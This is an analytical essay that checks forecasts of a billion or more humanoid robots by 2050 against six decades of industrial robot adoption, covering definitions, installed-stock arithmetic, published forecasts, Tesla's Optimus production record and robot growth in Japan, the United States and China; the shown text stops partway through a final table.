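# Testing humanoid robot forecasts against the history of industrial automation

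## What is being forecast and the terms needed to test it

A humanoid robot is a general-purpose machine with two arms, a torso and usually legs, meant to work in places built for people. Companies sold only a few thousand full-size humanoids in 2025, but some banks, robot makers and AI researchers expect a billion or more within a few decades. Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley expect almost a billion by 2050, according to Губайловский's Russian magazine article *Будет ли на Земле 1 миллиард роботов-гуманоидов к 2050 году*. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid named Optimus, expects a billion within a decade, according to Phillips (2026) in *Musk Said Robots Will Outproduce All Humans, Then Promised Austin 30,000 Jobs*.

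Industrial robots, the programmable arms that weld car bodies and stack pallets, have had much longer to spread. The first one started work in 1961. In 2025 the world's factories had five million in use, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association. A billion humanoids would be two hundred times as many machines in less than half the time.

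The gap does not refute the forecasts. A factory arm does a narrow set of jobs in one kind of building, whereas a robot that could do most manual work would have possible buyers almost everywhere. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) think demand for such a robot would be nearly unlimited if it cost a fraction of what a worker does. But anyone who forecasts a billion humanoids needs to explain what will go differently from the last sixty years. Checking that explanation requires carefully defined terms, starting with "robot".

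### Humanoids and other robots

IFR gives its working definition of a humanoid in the *Humanoid Robot Survey*, a form it uses to collect figures from manufacturers. A machine qualifies if it has a human-like torso, arms, human-like perception, and either legs or wheels. It should also be able to do tasks in an environment designed for humans without changes to that environment. This last requirement is the demanding one. A company that installs a factory arm usually arranges the workplace around it, with fixtures that hold each part in the same position and often a safety fence. The makers of humanoids want their machines to work in existing workplaces without such changes.

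Small changes in the definition of a humanoid can greatly change the count. IFR separates humanoids above 140 cm from shorter ones. The suppliers in its sample, which it does not scale up to the whole industry, sold about 7,000 of the taller kind in 2025, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Denain and Rivière estimate that makers produced about 16,000 humanoids that year. For the first half of 2026 alone, the consultancy Frost & Sullivan counted 36,000, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031* (2026), but that total included small, wheeled and pre-programmed models, and only 6,000 were full-size machines of the kind the forecasts are about. Two forecasters could therefore start from counts that differ by a factor of six before making any assumptions about growth. A study group at IEEE, the engineers'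 association, also heavily debated how to classify humanoids before it agreed on a method, according to The Robot Report.

Remote control further complicates the count. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reserves the word "robot" for mechanisms with some degree of autonomy, and it classes an arm that a person steers from a distance as a "robotic device". IFR notes that humanoids in current use often need a remote human operator. Some of the machines in today's counts may therefore not qualify as robots under the ISO definition, and a humanoid with a full-time operator moves a worker's labor elsewhere more than it replaces it.

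The definition of an industrial robot is older and tighter. ISO describes an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with at least three programmable axes, and Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, IFR's yearbook on industrial robots, explains each term:

- *Automatically controlled* means that the machine follows a task program, with nobody at a joystick.
- *Reprogrammable* means that a user can change its motions without altering its mechanics.
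- *Multipurpose* means that a user can adapt it to a different application, if necessary by altering the mechanics.
- A *manipulator* is a chain of segments that turn or slide against one another. The gripper or welding gun at the end does not count as part of it.
- An *axis* is a direction in which the robot moves, either along a line or around a joint.

The wheeled robots that carry goods through warehouses usually have no arm and fewer than three axes, so they fall outside this definition. IFR counts them as service robots, as Müller, Jurkat and colleagues (2025) explain in the service robot volume of *World Robotics 2025*. If a maker mounts an arm on such a platform, IFR counts the arm in its industrial statistics and the platform in its service statistics, so one machine appears twice. A robot vacuum is a consumer service robot, meaning a layperson can set it up and run it without training.

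| Machine | Work | IFR's category | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | Many tasks in places made for people (the aim) | Separate survey | About 7,000 full-size units sold |
| Industrial robot | Programmed tasks such as welding and handling | Industrial robot | More than 600,000 installed |
| Wheeled mobile robot | Moving goods | Professional service robot | 117,500 sold (all transport and logistics robots) |
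| Robot vacuum | Cleaning floors | Consumer service robot | 34.2 million sold (all consumer robots) |

Manufacturers can evidently make simple robots by the tens of millions. That is weak evidence about humanoids, which typically contain 20 to 40 precision gearboxes each, by Denain and Rivière's estimate. It is also a reason to ask which robots a forecaster means, because makers of consumer robots would sell a billion in about thirty years at the 2025 rate, with no growth.

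The argument for a human shape is that stairs, door handles, shelves and hand tools suit human bodies. To the extent that they do, IFR argues, a general-purpose robot with human proportions and movements could have an advantage. The commercial hope is that one machine can do many jobs, at a time when employers in most rich countries are short of workers. Musk has described the Tesla robot as a potential "generalized substitute for human labor" (TechRadar, *Quote of the day by Elon Musk*). The case for a human shape is weaker where the owner can redesign the workplace, because an arm on a wheeled base may then do the same job with fewer joints. In *Humanoid Robots* (2025), IFR expects humanoids to complement existing types of robot, not replace them, though many of its members sell those types and have a stake in the answer.

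### Shipments, stock and service life

Some forecasters predict how many robots makers will deliver in a given year, and others predict how many will be in use at a given date. Yearly deliveries are called shipments or installations. IFR prefers to count installations, meaning robots newly at work on a customer's site, but it accepts shipments because many suppliers know only those. The two counts can differ because a robot may spend months in transit, in a warehouse or with the firm that fits it into a production line, and a reseller may send it to another country without the maker's knowledge.

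The operational stock is the number of robots in use on a given date. It depends on yearly shipments and on the service life, the average number of years a robot works before its owner retires it.

Suppose a manufacturer ships 100 robots every year and each one works for 12 years. The stock of working robots is 100 after the first year, 500 after the fifth and 1,200 after the twelfth. From the thirteenth year on, the 100 new robots replace 100 that retire, so the stock stays at 1,200. The stock therefore grew for eleven years even though annual sales never changed. If the robots lasted only five years, the same sales would support a stock of 500.

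Industrial robots recently went through something close to this. Factories installed more than 500,000 a year for four consecutive years, ending with 542,000 in 2024, according to IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026). The stock still grew. IFR's *Record 4 Million Robots on Factory Floors Worldwide* (2024) reported that it had passed four million, and it reached five million in 2025, when installations rose again to about 600,000. The stock grew by only about 410,000 that year because other robots were retired.

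The difference, a little under 200,000, is the number of robots that IFR assumes have retired. For most countries nobody counts working robots directly. Müller explains that IFR adds up the installations of the last 12 years and treats every older robot as retired. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that 15 years might be more accurate. German and American tax rules let firms write robots off over five or six years. Müller thinks this probably understates how long robots last, but he expects the low-cost robots of recent years to work for less than five years. The five million is therefore an estimate that depends on the assumed service life. Full-size humanoids are too new on the market to have a comparable record, so anyone who forecasts their numbers has to assume a service life, and that choice matters as much as it did in the example.

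### Doubling times, S-curves and learning rates

The doubling time is how long production or stock takes to double at a steady growth rate. It is approximately 70 divided by the yearly percentage growth. The stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025, a pace at which it would double in about eight years. Production and stock can grow at different rates, so it is important to specify which is doubling. In the example above, production never doubles, while the stock doubles between the first and second years and again by the fourth.

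Denain and Rivière find that the production of robotic arms has lately been doubling about every eight years and that of humanoids every six months. At a six-month doubling time, production quadruples in one year and grows about a thousandfold in five. If that trend continued, makers would produce around 75 million humanoids a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière treat that number as very speculative. Going from a few hundred units to a few thousand is much easier than going from half a million to a million, and most of today's buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, so current sales are little guide to how many they would buy for work.

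The spread of a new product often follows an S-curve. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off at a ceiling as the remaining buyers run out. The early part of the curve looks much the same whatever the ceiling, so a few years of fast growth from a tiny base are consistent with a final stock of either ten million or ten billion humanoids.

Many forecasters also count on falling prices. Manufacturers tend to make a product more cheaply as they gain experience with it. The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production (the total number made so far) doubles. With a learning rate of 20%, a robot that costs $100,000 to make would cost $80,000 after one doubling and $64,000 after two. Doublings come quickly while few robots exist, but each one takes more robots than the last.

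### Past cases and present causes

One way to judge a forecast is to ask how fast similar things grew in the past. Forecasters often call these earlier products or episodes a "reference class". Another way is to take an "inside view", which means reasoning from the causes at work now, such as what the software can do, how long a factory takes to build, which parts are scarce, and who would buy the product.

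Denain and Rivière forecast humanoid production in two ways for a single scenario, in which robots become extremely useful and demand for them jumps at the end of 2027. They first looked at earlier jumps in demand, including those for tanks in the Second World War and drones during the war in Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, the annual growth factor (one year's output divided by the previous year's) rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar rise for humanoids would bring production to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. They also estimated how quickly factories and the supply of parts could expand. On that basis, they judge 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. The two ranges overlap, but the second estimate is lower, largely because producers would spend much of 2028 building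 capacity.

Past cases include delays nobody would have thought to list in advance. But the answer depends on which cases one picks, and a truly new cause would not show up in any of them. Denain and Rivière cannot tell whether their own cases are too hopeful or too cautious. Demand for a robot that replaces workers could be far larger than any wartime order, but wartime governments had the power to make whole industries change what they produced.

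An argument from causes can account for what is new, but it is only as good as its list of causes. Forecasters who forget an obstacle nearly always predict progress that is too fast. They may also have an interest in the result. Musk has tied Tesla's future growth to humanoids, as KSL reports in *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet*. That is a good reason to want an outside check on his forecast, though it does not make the forecast wrong.

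Much of the disagreement about humanoids is about how to weigh these two kinds of argument. If AI can soon run a robot body in any ordinary workplace, the slow spread of robot arms that could never do this may be a poor guide to how fast humanoids will spread. It would be an even poorer guide if robots began to build robots. Denain and Rivière mostly leave that possibility aside, along with superintelligent AI directing the work, and assume ordinary human managers and workers. Their numbers therefore cannot settle the objection that the history of robot arms is a poor guide, which needs a separate test.

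A full examination of a forecast uses both kinds of argument, and it can run in this order:

1. Turn the headline number into yearly production, with a stated date and service life.
2. Compare the result with how industrial robots spread from 1961 on, and with what people forecast for them along the way.
3. Choose other comparison cases and a growth curve, and see what speed and ceiling the forecast needs.
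4. Check the expected price against learning rates in manufacturing.
5. Work out whether buyers would gain from the robot at that price.
6. Check whether factories and suppliers of parts could expand fast enough.
7. Estimate how far robots that build robots could loosen those limits, and how soon.
8. Combine the answers into a probability.

The probability that the forecast comes true affects how urgently people should prepare for the effects of billions of humanoids on work, and for the harm that AI systems could cause through machines that move and handle things.

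## Turning a headline forecast into yearly production

A headline forecast such as a billion humanoids by 2050 is easier to judge as yearly production, which can be compared with the output of existing industries. The conversion requires a count of today's robots, an end date and an assumed service life.

### The published forecasts

Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) forecasts more than a billion humanoids in use by 2050. About 930 million would do simple, repetitive work, mainly in industry and commerce, and 80 million would be in homes.

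*More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Bank of America's analysts expect three billion humanoid robots by 2060. They place 62% of these in homes, which leaves about 1.1 billion elsewhere, not much more than the 930 million that Morgan Stanley expects outside homes by 2050. The two banks differ mostly over homes, where Morgan Stanley expects 80 million robots and Bank of America almost two billion. If ordinary families don't buy humanoids, Bank of America's forecast would fall by more than half, while Morgan Stanley's would change little.

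Musk has given several forecasts of how many humanoid robots there will be. In January 2024 he endorsed a prediction of a billion in the 2040s (Evans, 2024, *Elon Musk Backs Prediction of 1 Billion Humanoid Robots by 2040*). That October he told a conference in Riyadh that there would be at least 10 billion by 2040 (Saba and Makary, 2024, *Elon Musk*, Reuters). In May 2026 he expected at least 100 million, and perhaps a billion, within five years, but on September 1 he said a billion would take ten years, according to EconoTimes. His latest forecast, from an interview with Chinese state television later that month, is at least a billion in ten years, perhaps 10 billion in 15 and 100 billion in 20 (*马斯克预测未来世界*, 2026, on the Chinese business news site 每经网).

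He explains his forecast by saying that the number of robots could roughly double every year, according to InternetUA's *Маск прогнозує 100 млрд людиноподібних роботів* (2026), but that rate does not produce his numbers. Even by the broadest counts, manufacturers had made only about 100,000 humanoids by then. Ten annual doublings would multiply that by about a thousand, giving about 100 million, a tenth of his ten-year forecast. For the following decade, he expects a tenfold rise every five years, which is slower than doubling every year.

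Market research firms mostly forecast yearly shipments in nearer years, not the total number of robots in use. Smart Analytics Global expects shipments of 500,000 humanoid robots in 2030, according to TechNode, a site about Chinese technology, which took the figure from the Chinese outlet IT Home. IDC raised its 2030 forecast to more than 750,000, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). Bank of America expects 1.2 million.

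Berg Insight forecasts 26 million shipments in 2040, according to AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026). At the growth rate Berg gives, manufacturers would have shipped about 65 million humanoids in total by then. That total is compatible with a billion in 2050 only if the stock then grew by about 31% a year throughout the 2040s. Musk's figure of 10 billion by 2040 is about 150 times the 65 million implied by Berg's forecast.

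| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Quantity | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | May 2025 | Over 1 billion in use by 2050 | Sells research and advice to investors |
| Bank of America | March 2026 | 3 billion in use by 2060 | Sells research and advice to investors |
| Elon Musk | October 2024 | At least 10 billion by 2040 | Runs a company that is developing humanoids |
| Elon Musk | September 2026 | At least 1 billion by 2036, perhaps 10 billion by 2041 and 100 billion by 2046 | Same |
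| Berg Insight | September 2026 | 26 million shipped in 2040 | Sells market reports |
| IDC | September 2026 | Over 750,000 shipped in 2030 | Sells market data |
| Smart Analytics Global | 2026 | 500,000 shipped in 2030 | Sells market data |

All of these interests favor high numbers to some degree. Musk's is the most direct, since he has promised that Optimus will one day make up 80% of Tesla's value (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*). A bank can profit from investors' enthusiasm for a new industry, and a research firm has more to sell when companies believe that a market will be large. Agreement among these forecasters is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people with nothing to gain from high numbers.

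### How many humanoids there are now

Counts of humanoid robots for 2025 run from 7,000 to 35,000. The lowest count, from IFR, covers full-size machines for professional use. It leaves out consumer and military humanoids, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). The research firm Omdia estimated 13,318 shipments, according to Techstrong's *Bodies, Brains and the Real World* (2026). The highest count is from Frost & Sullivan, as reported by EconoTimes.

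Some of the gap comes from small robots. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree (2026) reported delivering more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, not counting wheeled models. That would be most of IFR's worldwide total, but IFR's minimum height of 140 cm probably excludes Unitree's main model, the G1. Unitree also made over 6,500 humanoids that year, about a thousand more than it delivered, so production counts can exceed shipment counts.

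For the first half of 2026, the estimates run from Smart Analytics Global's 19,100 to more than 40,000. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000, and IDC nearly 25,000. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives IDC's figures for the two largest manufacturers, AgiBot and Unitree, so we can see where the three research firms differ.

| Source of the count | Total, first half of 2026 | AgiBot | Unitree | All others |
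|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |
| Counterpoint Research | 22,000 | 9,700 | 7,000 | 5,300 |
| IDC | 25,000 | 8,600 | 5,000 | 11,400 |

IDC has the highest total of the three firms, even though it credits Unitree with the fewest robots. The difference comes from smaller manufacturers, where IDC's figure is more than twice as high as either of the other firms' figures. IDC probably tracks more companies or includes more kinds of machine.

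The estimate of more than 40,000 is for China alone. An industry body, the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100, presented it at a robot conference in Beijing. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports the number without saying what was counted. If it is right, and if AgiBot and Unitree shipped as many as Counterpoint Research estimates, other Chinese manufacturers must have shipped at least 23,000. That is more than four times Counterpoint's figure for all manufacturers worldwide except those two. A broad definition could explain the difference, as it explains most of Frost & Sullivan's 36,000.

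Reports also differ on China's share of the market, from 78% to 97%, mostly because they measure different things. Chinese companies made about 95% of the humanoids in IDC's count, and customers in China bought about 78% of them, according to Koetsier.

The estimates differ more sharply on what the robots do. Smart Analytics Global put industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of shipments, up from about half the year before. IDC found that about 69% went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centers, where robots practice tasks to produce training data for AI models. Counterpoint Research likewise put entertainment, research and data production above 60%, with 19% for reception and other services, 13% for manufacturing and 5% for warehouses and logistics.

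The discrepancy probably comes from how the firms use the word "commercial". A company that rents out dancing robots for trade fairs is a commercial customer, and Counterpoint notes that one of AgiBot's models is popular with such companies. If Smart Analytics Global classifies robots by customer and the other two firms classify them by task, all three could be describing much the same sales. By Counterpoint's figures, about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in six months.

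Other evidence supports the lower estimate of industrial use. Susanne Bieller, IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work, and that carmakers were testing them in single or double digits per plant. Interact Analysis reports in *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* that production rose from under 2,000 in 2024 to over 20,000 in 2025, while real-world use rose by just 10%. IFR's press release complicates this a little, because it describes the 7,000 as intended for uses beyond research and entertainment. But buyers may not use the robots as manufacturers intended, and Bieller was speaking about actual use.

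Laboratories and data centers do not need hundreds of millions of robots, but sales to them can fund better robots, which other buyers might then want.

Recent revisions favor the optimists. By mid-2026, Morgan Stanley had raised its estimate of that year's shipments in China from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). For worldwide shipments in 2026, Berg Insight expects 16,000, Counterpoint over 50,000, Smart Analytics Global 60,000 and Bank of America 90,000. The highest forecast is more than five times the lowest, even though the year is almost over. The forecasts differ mainly because forecasters disagree on what to count.

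### The growth that a forecast needs

Suppose that 10,000 humanoids were in use in 2025, a round number near the lower counts. A billion is 100,000 times as many. The yearly growth factor is the final stock divided by the starting stock, to the power of one over the number of years:

(1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000)^(1/25) ≈ 1.58

The stock would therefore have to grow by about 58% a year for 25 years, which means doubling every 18 months. (Dividing 70 by the percentage would give 14 months, but that shortcut is accurate only for slower growth.)

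Humanoid shipments are currently growing much faster than 58% a year. Counterpoint Research found that shipments in the first half of 2026 were almost four times those of a year earlier, and IDC found an even larger rise. Such growth would be hard to sustain for 25 years. By comparison, the stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025.

The uncertainty over the starting count makes surprisingly little difference to this result. With IFR's 7,000 as the starting point, the necessary growth is 61% a year, and with Frost & Sullivan's 35,000 it is 51%. At 58% growth, that whole fivefold difference is worth about three and a half years. The end date matters far more, as the same calculation for the other forecasts shows:

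| Forecast | Yearly growth from 10,000 in 2025 | Doubling time | Production in the final year if growth never slowed | Yearly replacements with a ten-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion by 2050 | 58% | 18 months | 370 million | 100 million |
| 3 billion by 2060 | 43% | 23 months | 910 million | 300 million |
| 10 billion by 2040 | 151% | 9 months | 6 billion | 1 billion |
| 1 billion by 2036 | 185% | 8 months | 650 million | 100 million |

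Bank of America's forecast of three billion humanoid robots requires slower growth than Morgan Stanley's forecast of one billion, because it allows ten more years. Either of Musk's forecasts would require much faster growth, with the stock of robots more than doubling every year for over a decade.

The last column is the stock divided by the service life. If a humanoid works for ten years, the owners of a billion humanoids must replace a tenth of them, or 100 million, in an average year. That is roughly the number of cars the world makes today. The same method gives about the right figure for cars. Lichtenberg puts the number of cars in the world at about 1.5 billion, and if each one lasts about 15 years, owners need 100 million new ones a year.

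Three billion humanoids would require three times the car industry's yearly output, indefinitely, and ten billion would require ten times. Musk discussed a hypothetical on this scale at a Tesla fan event in 2025, considering what the company would earn if it made a billion robots a year, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Predicts $30 Trillion From Tesla’s Robots, Calls AI ‘Supersonic Tsunami’* (2025). The comparison with cars covers only the number of units. A humanoid contains much less metal than a car but has more joints that need precise parts.

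A ten-year service life is a guess, and probably a generous one for early models. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Musk listed several problems Tesla had not yet solved, including how to keep the robot from wearing out after a month of use. If humanoids lasted five years, maintaining a stock of a billion would take 200 million replacements a year. If they lasted 15, it would take 67 million. Doubling the robots' service life would therefore increase the eventual stock as much as doubling the output of every factory.

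The fourth column shows why growth cannot stay at 58% until 2050. Factories would make about 370 million humanoids in that year. If the stock then stopped growing, owners would buy only replacements, which average 100 million a year. That would leave almost three quarters of the factories idle, and even more at first, because most of the robots would be nearly new. Manufacturers who saw this coming would stop expanding years earlier. So a plausible path to a billion by 2050 has growth well above 58% in the early years and well below it later.

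Morgan Stanley expects relatively slow adoption until the mid-2030s, which leaves about 15 years to make nearly all of the billion robots it forecasts. Manufacturers would have to make an average of about 67 million a year, not counting replacements.

Growth rates in published forecasts do not always match the numbers beside them, so they are worth recalculating too. Berg Insight forecasts growth from 16,000 shipments in 2026 to 26 million in 2040 and gives the rate as 63.7% a year, but growth over those 14 years would be almost 70% a year. The published rate fits 15 years exactly, so the 16,000 may be a figure for 2025. Lichtenberg gives Bank of America's growth from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030 as 86% a year, but those two numbers imply 91%. Neither discrepancy makes a material difference by 2030, but over 25 years a few percentage points of annual growth can double or triple the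 result.

### Tesla's targets and results

A manufacturer's production targets are also forecasts, and they can soon be checked. Tesla's goal of making at least 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 became public that March, and the company aimed for 50,000 in 2026. According to *Tesla's Elon Musk Scales Down Optimus Production Plan and Robotaxi Expansion Target* (Sun, 2025), employees repeatedly told Musk that the first goal was too ambitious. Tesla cut it to 2,000 within a few months. That summer, staff told Musk that they could make 2,000, but that problems with the hands would keep the robots from being very useful. Tesla then gave up the goal and went back to working on the design.

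By January 2026 Musk was predicting that production would be "agonizingly slow" at first, because almost every part of the robot was new, and "insanely fast" later, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. In mid-2026 he told investors that Optimus would be the hardest product Tesla had ever had to scale, according to a transcript of the call. A slow start followed by faster output is a reasonable account of how production of a new machine tends to go, but it is hard to test early on, since early output would also be slow if the fast phase never came.

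Tesla's output rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 to several hundred a week in August, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026), which cites reporting by The Information. Managers wanted a line capable of more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. Even if Tesla had made 1,000 every week from the start of August, it would finish 2026 with about 22,000, less than half of the 50,000 it had planned. Most of the robots stay at the company for testing, training and data collection. Those in its factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas, and they are not the version Tesla intends to sell.

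In October, Musk said that most of a line designed to build a million robots a year was in place at Tesla's plant in Fremont, California. According to Lambert, he expected the line to take at least a year to reach that rate, about 20,000 a week, and expected the first deliveries to outside customers around the end of 2027. Before then, Tesla has to solve problems with the hands, durability and AI. In December, Musk repeated the late-2027 date for production at scale without saying how many robots Tesla would build, and Tesla's own report still gave no figure for Optimus capacity, according to Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*.

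Tesla has missed dates before and still reached its production target. It planned to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by December 2017 and did so in the summer of 2018, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recalls. A delay of a year or two would matter little for a forecast for 2050 and would matter much more for a forecast of a billion robots by 2036, which requires the stock to almost triple every year. But with the Model 3, Tesla knew that people would buy a working car. Optimus is delayed partly because Tesla does not yet have a robot that can do general work.

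Some other manufacturers have done better. AgiBot aimed for 5,000 humanoids in 2025, according to *The Global Humanoid Robots Market 2026-2036*, and shipped at least 8,400 in the first half of 2026. Unitree delivered about as many in 2025 as Tesla had planned to make. Both companies sell many small robots for shows and research, which do not have to do a full day's factory work. Their success is good evidence that companies can make humanoids by the thousand, but weaker evidence of demand for robots that would replace workers.

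At full capacity, the Fremont line would make more humanoids a year than the 750,000 that IDC forecasts for the whole world in 2030, but only 1% of the yearly replacements needed for a billion robots with a ten-year life. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Tesla is putting up a building in Texas for a second line, with a long-term plan of 10 million a year. Keeping a billion humanoids in use would take ten lines of that size running continuously, and ten billion would take a hundred.

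## How industrial robots spread from 1961 to 2025 and what was forecast on the way

The published forecasts imply that the number of humanoids will grow by 43% to 185% a year for 11 to 35 years. The number of industrial robots grew by about 43% a year once, in the decade to 1984, when there were only thousands of them. Since then it has grown by about 10% a year.

### The first robots and Japan's lead

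General Motors put its first robot on an assembly line in 1961, according to LaWell's *That Was Then* (2017). The robot, called the Unimate, came from Unimation, a Connecticut company that Joseph Engelberger had founded to make it. It ran for 100,000 hours, or more than eleven years of continuous work, before it went to the Smithsonian Institution, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991). Other factories were slow to adopt robots, and by 1974 the United States had about 1,200.

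That count comes from Tani's *International Comparisons of Industrial Robot Penetration* (1987), which covers eight countries that together had more than 90% of the robots in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Japan's robot association also counted machines steered by hand and machines that repeat one fixed sequence, so Tani excluded both from the Japanese figures.

| Robots in use | 1974 | 1980 | 1984 |
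|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1,000 | 14,250 | 67,300 |
| United States | 1,200 | 3,400 | 14,550 |
| West Germany | 130 | 1,255 | 6,600 |
| United Kingdom, France, Italy, Belgium and Sweden | 255 (without Belgium) | 2,258 | 10,718 |
| Total | 2,585 | 21,163 | 99,168 |

The total rose 38-fold in ten years, which is 44% a year, or a doubling about every 23 months. More than two thirds of the increase came from Japan. In 1984 Japan had 56 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, while the United States had fewer than eight.

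Tani found that the number of robots per worker rose by about 47% a year in each of the six largest countries, which differed mainly in when they had started. The United States was 4.3 years behind Japan, West Germany 4.9 and the United Kingdom 7.5. This pattern explained 96% of the variation in the data, and Tani thought the lags could be used to predict how robots would spread in the countries that trailed Japan.

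This did not work for the United States, at least. Japan had 75 robots per 10,000 workers in 1985, so American factories should have reached that level by about 1990. In 1991 they had 37,000 robots, according to the Los Angeles Times, or roughly 19 per 10,000 workers if manufacturing employment had not changed much since 1985. The curve had closely fitted a decade of data, but within six years its forecast was about four times too high.

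### The American boom and slump

American manufacturers bought about 2,100 robots in 1981, according to an analyst's estimate in Hunt and Hunt's *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* (1983), a study from a Michigan employment research institute. American carmakers then began to modernize their plants. Robot makers in the United States shipped 3,060 robots in 1983 and 6,209 in 1985, according to the industry association's count in *Robots* (1987), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago newsletter. The number of robots in American factories reached 20,000 in 1985, almost six times as many as five years earlier.

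Robot shipments stopped growing in 1986, and some observers expected them to fall by up to 30% in 1987. Carmakers were cutting investment and, according to the Chicago Fed, having trouble with the new technology. GMFanuc, a joint venture of General Motors and the Japanese company Fanuc, lost $90 million in orders from carmakers, and its sales fell to a low of $103 million in 1987. General Motors canceled several large orders. Jeff Burnstein, who joined the American robot association in 1983 and later led its parent body, told LaWell that IBM, General Electric, Westinghouse and other big companies then left the robot business.

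The slump hurt American robot makers much more than it slowed robot use. The value of their shipments fell by a third between 1984 and 1989, while imports doubled, according to a US government study, *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry*. American factories kept adding robots, but the number in use grew by only about 11% a year from 1985 to 1991, after growing 43% a year in the first half of the decade. Sales in 1990 were probably between 3,000 and 5,000 robots. An executive at the robot maker Motoman recalled the lower figure in the Association for Advancing Automation's *Automation Advances Expand Robot Applications* (2001). The higher figure assumes that orders ran all year at the third-quarter rate given in the government study.

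The Chicago Fed attributed Japan's much greater success with robots, an American invention, to subsidies and to the design of the machines. Japan offered low-interest loans to robot makers and tax incentives to buyers, and its robots were often simpler and cheaper. American engineers had put much effort into sophisticated robots that copied how people work, while factories needed help using the robots that already existed. Many people in the American industry disagreed and blamed overcautious customers. The economist Edwin Mansfield's findings fit the Chicago Fed's explanation a little better. In *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, Japan's advantage in robotics seems to grow as work moves from research toward the market.

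### The long plateau

Robot installations in Japan peaked in 1990 at more than 60,000. The economy slumped in 1992 and 1993. By 1997 more than two thirds of the robots supplied in Japan were replacements for old ones, and in 1998 factories took more robots out of service than they installed, according to *UN World Robot Statistics 1999*. Japan installed 36,219 robots in 2025, by IFR's count, about 40% fewer than in 1990, though the older figure may include some simple machines that IFR would now leave out.

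The number of robots in American factories grew, so "plateau" is too strong a word for the United States. It rose to about 110,000 by the end of 2000, according to Assembly Magazine, and to 158,000 in 2005, four times as many as in 1991. That is growth of about 11% a year. LaWell describes almost two decades of stagnation and false starts, and orders were uneven. They fell by 13% in 2000 and did not beat their 1999 record until 2005. The industry had planned for 40% growth a year, so it could reasonably have experienced 11% as stagnation.

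### China's second wave

China started late but overtook every other country. It bought about 15,000 robots in 2011, when rising wages were pushing its manufacturers to automate, according to Tobe's *What's happening to the big industrial robot stocks?* (2012). In 2015 it bought roughly 69,000, about twice as many as Japan, Fortune (2017) reported. In 2024 it installed 295,000, or 54% of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). In 2025 it installed 354,000, or 59%. China's stock of robots passed one million in 2021 and two million in 2024, according to China Daily.

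If these counts are comparable, annual installations in China grew by about 46% a year from 2011 to 2015 and by about 18% a year over the next ten years. So even China, with a huge manufacturing sector and a government that had made robots a national priority, kept up the pace of the early 1980s for only about four years. The president of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) credits the growth to the country's robotics strategy, which began about a decade ago. Chinese robot makers have also gained from the boom. According to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), their share of the home market rose from 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2024, then slipped to 55%.

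All of the 11% global increase in robot installations in 2025 came from China. Factories outside China installed about 247,000 robots in 2024 and about the same number in 2025. Installations rose by 12% in the United States and 15% in India, but fell by 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany.

China still has fewer robots per manufacturing employee than the leading countries. South Korea has 1,066 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, Singapore 873 and Germany 469, and the world average is 152, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026). China had 166 and Japan 446 in the previous year's figures, reported by the electronics trade site I-Connect007. Chinese factories therefore have room for many more robots, but IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by only 5% to 10% a year through 2029, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market*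 (2026).

### Growth over the whole period

No single series covers all 64 years on one definition, but the counts above are enough for approximate growth rates.

| Period | Place | Stock at start | Stock at end | Growth per year | Installations, last year of period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1984 | Eight countries | 2,600 | 99,000 | 44% | At least 31,000 |
| 1980–1985 | United States | 3,400 | 20,000 | 43% | 6,200 (shipments) |
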